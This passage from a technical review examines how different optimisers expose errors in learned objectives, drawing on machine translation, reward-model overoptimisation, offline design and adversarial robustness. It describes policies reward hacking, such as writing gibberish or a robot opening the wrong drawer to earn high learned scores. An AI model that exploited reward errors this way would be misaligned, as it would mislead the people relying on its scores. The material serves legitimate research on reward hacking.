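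Engineers can also optimise the generator's input and leave its weights fixed. *ReNO* (2024) runs gradient ascent on the random noise from which the generator makes its picture, to maximise the sum of several reward models' scores and a term that regularises the noise. The search can return only pictures that the original generator could already draw. Clark and colleagues changed the weights, and found that shrinking those changes after training preserved a second reward model's score better than a KL penalty or early stopping.

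The policy that wrote gibberish exploited errors in its reward model without needing exact gradients, and so did the image generators in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026). These generators were trained with reinforcement learning, and under a wide range of rewards they reached high scores with unrealistic pictures full of visual artefacts. The paper reports that earlier researchers had recommended reinforcement learning as the more robust choice because they thought exact gradients made an optimiser especially prone to exploiting errors. Gradients may still speed up the discovery of errors.

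### When the winners are readable

Only the one-token answers are proven maxima among these results, and they are readable. Every other search gives only a lower bound on the highest possible score. A sensible result from a chatbot or an image generator may only show that the optimiser rarely produces anything else, as with the restrained searches for pictures. The gibberish that beat GPT-5 came from one search over all token sequences, and a chatbot under an ordinary KL penalty would be very unlikely to write it.

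Readability is also a poor guide to how much harm a winning input does. A person or a simple fluency checker would immediately reject a page of "BrowserAnimationModule", and text without punctuation is nearly as easy to catch. But a robot that smoothly opens the wrong drawer would pass any test of whether its movements look natural, while its success rate kept rising. Somebody would have to check which drawer it opened to notice the error, and the learned reward was meant to supply that judgement.

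## Do different optimisers find different errors in the same objective?

The searches that found gibberish and "LOVE" in asterisks ran on different reward models. To see how the choice of optimiser affects the errors found, researchers have to run several optimisers on the same learned objective. They have come closest to this in machine translation, and have made rougher comparisons with chatbot reward models and in the design of DNA, proteins and robots.

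### Exact search in machine translation

Stahlberg and Byrne ran three searches with one English–German translation model on the 2,169 sentences of a standard test set. Greedy search added the most probable next token at each step. Beam search, with a width of ten, kept ten partial translations at each step. Exact search pruned the tree of possible translations, as described earlier. It tried the end-of-sentence token first at every step, because finding a complete translation early raises the pruning threshold and lets the search skip more of the tree.

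The three searches differ in strength, but all choose from the same set of translations. BLEU stands in for the true objective. It scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases the translation shares with one written by a person.

| Search | Sentences where it missed the highest learned score | Empty translations | Length relative to the human translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
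| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 1.02 | 29.3 |
| Beam, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 0.06 | 2.1 |

Exact search always finds the translation the model scores highest, so its poor translations come from errors in the model's scores. Moving from greedy to beam search raised BLEU by one point, but moving from beam to exact search lowered it by 28. All three searches used the same model, which scored the empty translation highest for 51.8% of the sentences even when beam search was returning reasonable German.

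The model multiplies together one probability per token, so long translations get low probabilities. Suppose it gives every token of a correct translation a probability of 0.6 and gives the empty translation 1 in 10,000. A correct translation of 20 tokens then has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, which is lower than that of the empty one. Beam search is still unlikely to return the empty translation, because at the first step it competes with single words. A beam that keeps ten candidates discards it if ten of those words have probabilities above 1 in 10,000, as they easily can. The correct translation only falls below 1 in 10,000 many steps later. Stahlberg and Byrne identify this failure to compare partial translations of different lengths as one of the main sources of search errors, but it also usually keeps beam search from exposing the model's worst flaw, which is that it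 can rate an empty translation above a correct one.

The flaw worsens with sentence length, as expected from the multiplication. For source sentences of more than 40 tokens, the highest-scoring translation was almost always empty. Other models had the same flaw. A recurrent network ranked the empty translation first for 47.7% of sentences, a convolutional one for 41.2%, and a larger and better version of the original model for 25.8%.

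Ordinary users see a milder version of this problem when they widen the beam. According to the survey *Neural Machine Translation*, BLEU peaks at a width of ten and then falls as the translations become too short, which researchers call the beam search curse. Widening the beam is also an inefficient way to remove search errors. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, a width of 100 took ten times as long as a width of ten and still failed to find the model's highest-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences.

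### How much of the damage came from length

Stahlberg and Byrne barred exact search from returning translations less than a quarter as long as the source sentence. This stopped the search from returning empty translations, but many of the new ones were still too short, at between 0.3 and 0.5 times the length of the source.

Next they had exact search find the highest-scoring translation of the same length as beam search's output. This takes much longer, so they could report results for only 48.3% of the test set. On those sentences, both searches scored 37.0 BLEU. Exact search scored 37.9 when they gave it the length of the human translation. Exact search did no harm once the length was right, so a single flaw, the preference for short output, had caused most of the damage.

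Their last experiment changed the objective. Dividing a translation's log-probability by its length removes most of the advantage of short output. It also breaks the simple pruning rule, because an extra word can now raise the score, so the exact search kept a separate threshold for each length. These are the BLEU scores on the same 48.3% of sentences:

| Search | Log-probability | Log-probability divided by length |
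|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Beam, width 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 |

Which objective is better depends on the search. Plain log-probability scores 0.7 points higher with a beam of ten, but dividing it by length scores 9.2 points higher with exact search. The weak form of the claim predicts such reversals. The right-hand column also shows that an objective can give almost the same result under weak and exact search.

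The averages hide a lot of variation between sentences. He, Sun and colleagues (2023) report in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors* that fewer than 30% of their test sentences suffered from the curse or from search errors. That is well below the 57.7% that Stahlberg and Byrne found for search errors alone, but the rate varies a lot between models, and Stahlberg and Byrne's larger model had search errors on only 32.1% of sentences. For most sentences in He and colleagues' tests, even an imperfect method like beam search found an output with a higher learned probability than the human translation. These problems were milder in a model with 95% accuracy but did not disappear. He and colleagues conclude that searching for still higher probabilities is not a promising way to improve translation.

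### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one reward model

With chatbot reward models, researchers can only compare imperfect optimisers. In the best-known comparison, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n and PPO against each small reward model and recorded the gold model's score.

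With both optimisers, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far each optimiser had gone by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. They found that two formulas fitted the gold score, measured from the starting policy's average:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α governs the initial gain, β governs how strongly further optimisation pulls the gold score down, and each optimiser has its own values of both. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula for the gold score cannot be right very close to the start, where it implies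 an infinitely steep rise.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, without deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it still fitted when they checked it with up to 60,000. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the check extended the tested range of KL divergence from about 6 to about 10.

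The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single α for every size, so a larger reward model improved the result only by lowering β. They suspect the two constants reflect different errors. Normally distributed noise in the learned score can lower α, but it cannot make the true score peak, because the true score still rises with the learned one. They attribute most of β to responses unlike those in the training data, where the reward model's score no longer tracks quality.

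Best-of-n and PPO differ in both strength and reach, so the two formulas don't show which difference matters.

A fairer comparison puts the learned score on the horizontal axis. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when plotted this way, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between learned and gold scores than best-of-n, which means more error for the same learned score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score. The two optimisers therefore found somewhat different errors in the same reward model, although the difference was smaller than the two formulas imply.

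Using a larger policy had surprisingly little effect on how much error optimisation exposed. Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter starting policy with a 6-billion-parameter one and kept the reward model the same. The larger policy began with better responses and gained less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and gold scores was nearly the same. They tested only two policy sizes, so a pattern could still emerge over a wider range.

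### Why equal KL divergence does not mean equal exposure to error

Engineers often use KL divergence to limit how far optimisation can go. This works well within a single method, and Gao and colleagues got clean curves of gold score against KL divergence for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it, so they conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between algorithms.

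KL divergence counts every change in the policy's probabilities, whether or not the change has anything to do with the score. The earlier example with rare flaws, which make up 0.01% of the base distribution, shows how much this matters. Each of these three policies has a KL divergence of about 0.96 from the base distribution:

- The first always opens with a greeting that appears in 38% of the base distribution's responses and is otherwise unchanged. If the greeting has nothing to do with the flaws, the policy returns a flaw 0.01% of the time, as before.
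- The second is best-of-6, which returns a flaw 0.06% of the time.
- The third returns a flaw 15% of the time and otherwise draws from the ordinary responses in their usual proportions.

The third policy is exposed to 250 times as much error as best-of-6 at the same KL divergence. No policy with a divergence of 0.96 could return flaws much more than 15% of the time, but two optimisers with that divergence can return them at very different rates below that limit.

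KL divergence grows differently in policy optimisation than in best-of-n. In best-of-n, it grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of responses drawn. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy the last one produced, and Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Some of this divergence has no effect on either score.

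In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with a penalty on KL divergence had higher learned scores at a given divergence than policies trained without it, but no better gold scores, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Two optimisers on one pool of responses

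Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer and larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a fixed chatbot and made both optimisers choose from that pool, so both could reach the same responses.

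The two optimisers were best-of-n and exponential tilting, which is the ideal policy under a KL penalty, restricted to the pool. A weaker penalty strengthens the search, as a larger n does for best-of-n.

Aouad and colleagues studied how the highest gold score an optimiser can reach depends on M, the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues had found that more data helped but had no clean formula. In the new experiment, the peak score followed a straight line in √log M for both optimisers. For the smallest reward model, this line explained 99.2% of the variation under best-of-n and 99.1% under tilting. When about a third of the 300,000 labels were flipped, the figures were 95.1% and 94.7%. Despite these close fits, the exact form is uncertain, because for the smallest reward model log M without the square root fits about as well.

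They also prove a limit that applies to every optimiser. Suppose that true scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of all possible responses suits a given prompt. A policy with a KL divergence of K from the base distribution can then gain at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The term in K would apply even with a perfect reward model. The best of n normally distributed scores lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n, so the gain grows as √(2K). This matches the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves. The term in M reflects the limited information in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about the quality of any others, so an optimiser can do no better than pick the best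 of those 2pM.

More data therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4. The ceiling also applies only to gains, not to how much a particular optimiser will lose by searching too hard, so it cannot serve as the optimiser-free measure of damage that would count against the strong form of the claim.

Best-of-n and tilting gave similar results when they chose from the same pool, but best-of-n and PPO needed different formulas in the older experiment. This suggests that part of the older difference came from which outputs each method could reach. The evidence is indirect because Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and compared peaks across amounts of data, not whole curves. They list policy training and real human preferences as the next things to test.

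The formula for reinforcement learning also seems to hold beyond PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent the decline in win rate, and may have made it worse. In translation, though, dividing by length had removed almost all the harm from stronger search.

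### Designs for robots, proteins and materials

Engineers who design molecules or machines often have a fixed set of past experiments and no cheap way to run new ones. They train a model, called a surrogate, to predict how well a design will perform, and then search for the design with the highest prediction. The simplest search is gradient ascent, starting from a good design in the data.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compares several optimisers on seven such problems. CMA-ES, an alternative to gradient ascent, draws a batch of random designs, shifts its sampling towards the ones with the best predictions, and repeats. Bayesian optimisation accounts for the surrogate's uncertainty when it chooses designs. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the table gives the true score of the best one, averaged over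 eight trials.

| Problem | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent | CMA-ES | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of a four-legged robot ("Ant") | 0.565 | 0.293 | 1.214 | 0.819 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.604 | 0.550 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.465 | 0.402 |
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.054 | 0.254 |
| DNA that binds a given protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.953 | 0.798 |

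No optimiser is safe on every problem. Gradient ascent turned good robot bodies into bad ones but improved the fluorescent protein, while CMA-ES improved the robot bodies on average but made the protein worse. The CMA-ES trials on the robot body varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.732, but the other three results on these two problems are clear.

These results are weaker evidence than the translation experiment. The methods all learned from the same data, but they did not necessarily search the same surrogate. The table also omits the learned scores, so a bad design could mean that the optimiser exploited an error or that it searched badly. For the superconductors and the protein, the "true" score comes from another learned model. The methods can also differ in how strongly they optimise and how far they can search. Gradient ascent with a fixed number of steps, for example, can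 move only a limited distance from its starting design.

Trabucco and colleagues propose to train the surrogate against the optimiser that will search it. During training, they run 50 steps of gradient ascent from designs in the data and lower the surrogate's predictions wherever this search ends up. The training loss is

½ × (average squared error on the data) + w × (average prediction at the designs the search finds − average prediction on the data)

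where w sets how cautious the surrogate should be. Subtracting the average prediction on the data stops training from simply lowering every prediction. Under certain assumptions and with a large enough w, the average prediction at the designs found by the search does not exceed their average true score. The final search also takes 50 steps, so that it stays where training has made the surrogate cautious.

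This surrogate achieved an average normalised score of 0.985 over the seven problems, compared with 0.750 for an ordinary surrogate searched with the same kind of gradient ascent. In the two problems where Trabucco and colleagues tracked the true score at every step, that score also stayed high more reliably as the search continued. However, the guarantee covers only designs that gradient ascent can reach in 50 steps from the data, so an engineer who switched to CMA-ES could not rely on it.

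### DNA sequences

Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory DNA Sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning*, made a better-controlled comparison. They searched for short DNA sequences that strongly increase a gene's activity in a given cell type. As a stand-in for the true objective, they used an oracle, a neural network trained on all the laboratory measurements. They trained surrogates on a subset of these measurements that excluded the sequences with the highest measured activity.

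The optimisers included CMA-ES, Bayesian optimisation, the evolutionary methods PEX and AdaLead, and the paper's own method, TACO, which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to generate DNA sequences. The table gives the oracle's average score for the best 16 sequences from each method in K562, a line of human blood cells. The first column of scores comes from optimising against the oracle itself, and the others come from optimising against surrogates trained only on sequences below the 95th or the 60th percentile of activity.

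| Optimiser | Oracle | Surrogate, below 95th percentile | Surrogate, below 60th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEX | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| TACO | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| AdaLead | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| CMA-ES | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Searching the oracle directly shows how strong each optimiser is when the objective has no error. PEX came first in that test and CMA-ES last, but with the poorest surrogate CMA-ES came first and PEX last. The regret from using that surrogate, which is the difference between the first and last columns, was 0.45 for PEX but only 0.07 for CMA-ES. The pattern was the same in the other two cell lines, where the regret was 0.31 and 0.40 for PEX and 0.14 and 0.13 for CMA-ES.

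The effect of replacing the better surrogate with the poorer one therefore depends on the optimiser. In K562 cells, the replacement made the result 0.26 worse under PEX and no worse under CMA-ES. This supports the weak form of the claim.

The surrogate's errors are a more likely cause of PEX's losses than poorer starting sequences. Starting sequences could matter because PEX, as an evolutionary method, modifies sequences it already has. But when PEX searched the oracle, it reached 0.94 or 0.95 with each of three starting sets of weak sequences. Scores varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.09 in the last column, so small differences there mean little.

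Yang and colleagues also tracked the oracle's score during a search. In one run on yeast DNA, the surrogate's score and the oracle's rose together for about 80 rounds. The surrogate's score then jumped and kept climbing, while the oracle's spiked briefly and then declined.

They tested gradient ascent separately, again in K562 cells. Gradient ascent needs inputs that can change smoothly, so they let each position hold a mixture of DNA's four letters and converted the mixtures into real sequences to score them. This let the search reach inputs that no DNA molecule could match. Each further step also raises the learned score and moves the input further from where it began, so the search's strength and reach increase together. With the surrogate trained below the 95th percentile, the oracle's score for the real sequences rose sharply and then dropped, while the surrogate's score kept rising.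 With the one trained below the 60th percentile, the oracle's scores for the mixtures rose and fell in a similar way.

Despite these declines, Yang and colleagues describe the overall results of gradient ascent as surprisingly good. They had expected it to produce sequences that scored well with the surrogate but badly with the oracle, and they cannot fully explain why this mostly did not happen. The relation between DNA and gene activity may be regular enough for a surrogate to learn the right trends from weak sequences alone. Alternatively, the oracle may share the surrogate's mistakes, since both use the same network design and learned from overlapping data. Measuring the final sequences in living cells would help to distinguish these explanations.

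## How do an objective's flaws change the search itself?

The comparisons so far changed the optimiser and kept the learned objective fixed, but one can also do the reverse. An optimiser uses the scores to choose where to search next, so if they provide no useful direction, even a good algorithm stops far below the highest score. Optimiser error therefore depends on the objective as well as the algorithm. A flawed objective can also look sound only because the search failed to find its flaws.

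### Classifiers that only looked robust

After the discovery of adversarial examples, researchers proposed many defences, which are ways of building classifiers that resist small directed changes. They usually tested a defence by using gradient search to look for small changes in pixel values, often up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, that produced a wrong label. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after this search. It is an upper limit on the share that would survive every allowed change, because another search may find errors that the first one missed.

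Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven owed their apparent robustness to gradient masking, which means that the classifier's gradient gives a search no useful direction. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. These are four of the six:

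| Defence | Why gradient search failed | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Scores change in jumps | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding pictures from clean patches and similar methods | No usable gradient, random choices | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Gradient differs on every run | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the picture first | Gradient vanishes or explodes in a long computation | 46% | 9% |

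Thermometer encoding replaces a pixel's brightness with ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually changes none of these digits, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues replaced this stepped encoding with a smooth function when they computed the gradient, but still used the real classifier to get the label. To attack another defence, which randomly resizes the image, they averaged the gradient over many random choices, an attack its designers had called computationally impossible.

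The two accuracy columns sometimes describe different networks, because Athalye and colleagues worked with their own versions of the defences. But they also ran both the designers' attack and their own on a network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training. Its accuracy was 80% under the designers' attack and 30% under theirs, so the extra errors were there before their attack found them. This counts against the strong form of the claim. The first tests can have overestimated robustness only if a classifier can have errors that no search has found yet.

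Adversarial training alone was an exception. Athalye and colleagues could not push an adversarially trained classifier below the accuracy its designers had claimed, and it remained 47% accurate. Adding thermometer encoding made the classifier less robust, because the combined network trained against the designers' weaker search and learned to resist only the changes that search could find.

### The same optimisers in a different order

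Even the units of a score can stop a search. A standard attack raises the loss −log p, where p is the classifier's probability for the correct category y. If z is a category's raw score, the gradient of this loss is

−(1 − p)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i

where the sum runs over the wrong categories. Suppose the correct category's raw score leads by 200. The wrong categories then have probabilities of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, and the whole gradient disappears. Dividing every raw score by ten changes no label, but it cuts the lead to 20 and leaves probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which a program can still follow.

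In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) describe a published defence that kept almost all its accuracy when attacked by gradient search on the standard loss. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant was enough to make the same search much more effective.

AutoAttack runs four searches on each picture and counts the classifier as wrong if any of them succeeds. Two are gradient searches that adjust their own step size, one using the standard loss and the other using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the classifier's scores. The third looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign another category. The fourth makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. The table shows the accuracy of four classifiers of small colour photographs after each search. Classifier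 A is adversarially trained, and the other three use different defences.

| Classifier | Gradient, standard loss | Gradient, scale-free loss | Smallest change | Random changes | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| B | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 0% |
| C | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| D | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

No ranking of these searches from weak to strong holds for all four classifiers. Random changes did worst on A and C but best on D. The search for the smallest change broke B completely but found no new errors in D, whose accuracy stayed at 79.3%, the same as on unaltered pictures. An engineer who had seen only the results on A would have expected the three gradient-based searches to be about equally good on every classifier.

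Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers and measured robust accuracy below the published figure for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers, and for eight of those it exceeded 30. One digit classifier fell from a published 64% to zero.

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Its fixed settings stop researchers from tuning a test badly, but no fixed settings can suit every defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried attacks adapted to them. They conclude that nobody can automate such attacks, because each defence needs its own. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*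 (2026) cites a good-practice checklist, which says researchers should adapt their attacks, use several different kinds and check that each search has stopped improving.

Masking has kept misleading researchers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced a recent defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. Masking can also occur without an unusual component. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found it in networks whose gradients can be computed at every step. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, reports it in some versions of a well-established form of adversarial training and describes reliable evaluation as contested.

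Some results give masking away. If a search may change every pixel to any value, it can turn a picture into anything, so it should always succeed. Yet in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies such attacks to voting, one repeated gradient search with this freedom still left a network 16% accurate. Athalye and colleagues list four more signs:

- A single gradient step beats many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient beats one with it.
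- Random sampling finds errors where gradient search finds none.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a classifier can pass all five checks even when its robustness comes from gradient masking.

### Reward models that give the policy little to learn from

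A reward model can also slow policy optimisation even if it ranks every response correctly. If it gives nearly the same score to all the responses that a policy is likely to write, none scores far above average and the policy hardly changes.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses y and y′ that the policy π writes to the same prompt:

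Var(R̂) = ½ E[(R̂(x, y) − R̂(x, y′))²]

Their main theorem concerns the time t that training needs to raise the policy's average score by a chosen amount γ:

t ≥ c × (average of Var(R̂) over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

The minimum time for the score to rise depends on the reward variance under the starting policy. If that variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This holds whether the score is the learned one or the true one. The proof shows that low variance makes both the gradient and its rate of change small, so the policy can't quickly escape to a steeper region. The constant c in the bound depends on the KL penalty, the maximum response length, the policy's network and γ, but not on the reward model's accuracy.

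This is only a lower limit on the time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress. But *MMR1* (2025) proves that for REINFORCE, a simple policy-optimisation algorithm, the expected improvement is at least proportional to the variance. The paper uses this result to choose training prompts.

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores. It can therefore rank every response correctly but space the scores so closely that their variance is tiny and the policy learns arbitrarily slowly. Razin and colleagues also construct a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good response a much higher score than the rest, and the policy learns that response quickly. They stress that accuracy does not inherently make a reward model worse for training, since some reward models train policies well and others poorly at almost any level of accuracy.

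Flat scores are a defect only for an optimiser that depends on the spacing between them. Best-of-n uses only their order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for it, however close together the scores are.

When learned scores are nearly flat, methods for separating model error from optimiser error can also disagree. Suppose a good response has a true score of 1 and a learned score of 0.501, and a bad one has a true score of 0 and a learned score of 0.500. A policy that stays with the bad response has an optimiser error of only 0.001 but a regret of 1. Subtracting the optimiser error from the regret leaves 0.999 to be counted as model error. Under Ng's test, the failure is a search error, because the better response has the higher learned score. Yet either changing the spacing of the reward model's scores or switching to best-of-n could fix the problem.

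### Accurate and inaccurate teachers compared

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on different rewards. A larger reward model served as the gold model. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the language model's own responses. A sixth reward was the gold model with its scores moved closer together, which kept every ranking correct. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

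| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on responses from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed gold model raised the gold score much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model even raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model itself. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. Which model is better to train on can therefore depend on when training stops.

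After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in the gold score was 0.83. The correlation with that rise was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and 0.94 for an average of variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from only six rewards, one of which was built to be accurate but have low variance. Razin and colleagues note that the relation with accuracy can differ for other sets of reward models.

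A reward model's variance also depends on the policy that writes the responses. A reward model that singles out a particular kind of excellent response gives a useful signal to a policy that sometimes writes such responses, but almost none to a policy that never does. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several starting policies, the best reward model varied with the policy. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in its own score, but this rise did not carry over to the gold score because the reward model was inaccurate.

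Multiplying all the scores by ten would multiply their variance by a hundred, but it would also amplify the noise in the gradient estimate, which engineers compute from a sample of responses. When the scores are nearly equal, that noise can dominate the estimate. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying the scores made no difference to the trends.

### Which reward errors affect training

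Reward variance sums up a reward model's effect on a policy in one number. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, look at individual errors and sort them by how they affect the rise in true score:

| Response | Error in its learned score | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any response except the best | Wrong, but below the policy's starting average | Benign |
| Improbable under the starting policy | Any | Benign |
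| Mediocre, but more probable than the best | Too low | Can be beneficial |
| Bad, but more probable than the best | Above the starting average, below the best response's score | Harmful, because training can stall |
| Bad | Above the best response's score | Harmful, because the policy may learn to write it |

The theory covers a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. Each possible response y has a fixed list of numbers φ(y), its features. The policy multiplies these by adjustable weights and adds up the results to get the response's logit, a raw score that the softmax turns into a probability. Training follows the exact gradient of the average learned score in very small steps, without a KL penalty. The logit of y then changes at the rate

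π(y)A(y)‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z)A(z)⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

where π(y) is the current probability of y, and the advantage A(y) is its learned score minus the policy's current average. The sum runs over all other responses z, and ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ measures how similar two responses' features are.

The first term is the response's own effect on its logit. It is negative when the response scores below average, so an error in that score usually does no harm. The second term can still raise the logit if similar responses score well. Both terms weight each response by its probability, so an error on an improbable response has little influence at first.

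The robot that opened the wrong drawer is probably an example of a harmful error in the middle range, because its reward model scored wrong-drawer attempts above average but slightly below successes.

### Protection that fades with training

Flaws on unfamiliar responses seem to be exactly the errors that policy optimisation would ignore, since the starting policy rarely writes such responses. Shang and colleagues prove that this holds for a limited time. Suppose the learned and true scores differ only on a set of responses Z, by at most Δ. Training on either score gives policies that stay within a distance ε of each other up to time T, provided that the starting probability of Z is at most

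2ε / (Δ × exp(10B²T))

B is the largest length of any response's feature list, and the distance ε is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies assign to the same set of responses. Time is roughly the number of training steps multiplied by the step size.

The permitted probability shrinks exponentially as training continues. With ε = 0.01, Δ = 2 and B = 1, it is about one in 2 million at T = 1, one in 50 billion at T = 2 and one in a quadrillion at T = 3. The earlier guarantee for best-of-n weakens much more slowly, in proportion to n.

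The formula gives a sufficient condition, so errors more probable than this may stay harmless for much longer. If no two responses share features, the logit of a flawed response with a starting probability of one in 10,000 barely changes at first, and the response may need thousands of units of time to become dominant. Shared features can speed this up, since the policy can move towards a flaw through similar responses that it already writes. The policy that learned to write high-scoring gibberish started with text that scored worse than random tokens, so a low starting score and rare successes did not protect that reward model during long training.

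### When a correct score holds the policy back

Beneficial errors are the most surprising category. Suppose there are 81 possible responses with no shared features. The best has a true score of 1 and a starting probability of 1%. A mediocre one has a score of 0.8 and a probability of 20%. The other 79 each have a score of −1 and a probability of 1%.

The policy's average score is −0.62, which gives the best response an advantage of 1.62 and the mediocre one 1.42. But the mediocre response is 20 times as probable, so its logit rises about 18 times as fast, and the probability of the best response falls. At T = 60, the policy produces the mediocre response about 99% of the time and the best one less than 0.1% of the time. Nearly all its responses now have the same score, so the reward variance is very small and training almost stops.

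If the mediocre response instead has a learned score of −1, which is wrong by 1.8, only the best response scores above average, and by T = 60 the policy writes it about 90% of the time. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with these three scores. They also prove that the delay caused by the correct score grows without limit as the best response's starting probability shrinks. If the mediocre and best responses have similar features, learning one need not prevent the policy from learning the other, but if their features oppose each other, the policy may never reach the best response.

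Choosing by starting reward variance would have picked the wrong teacher in this example. The variance is 0.54 with the correct scores and 0.04 with the wrong score. This doesn't contradict the theorem about variance, which gives only a minimum time, but it means an engineer can't choose between reward models by starting variance alone.

Shang and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. They gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two added instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained it with GRPO. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed. The other gave a full point for following both and nothing otherwise. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one with the half-point reward, but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards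 tended to work well.

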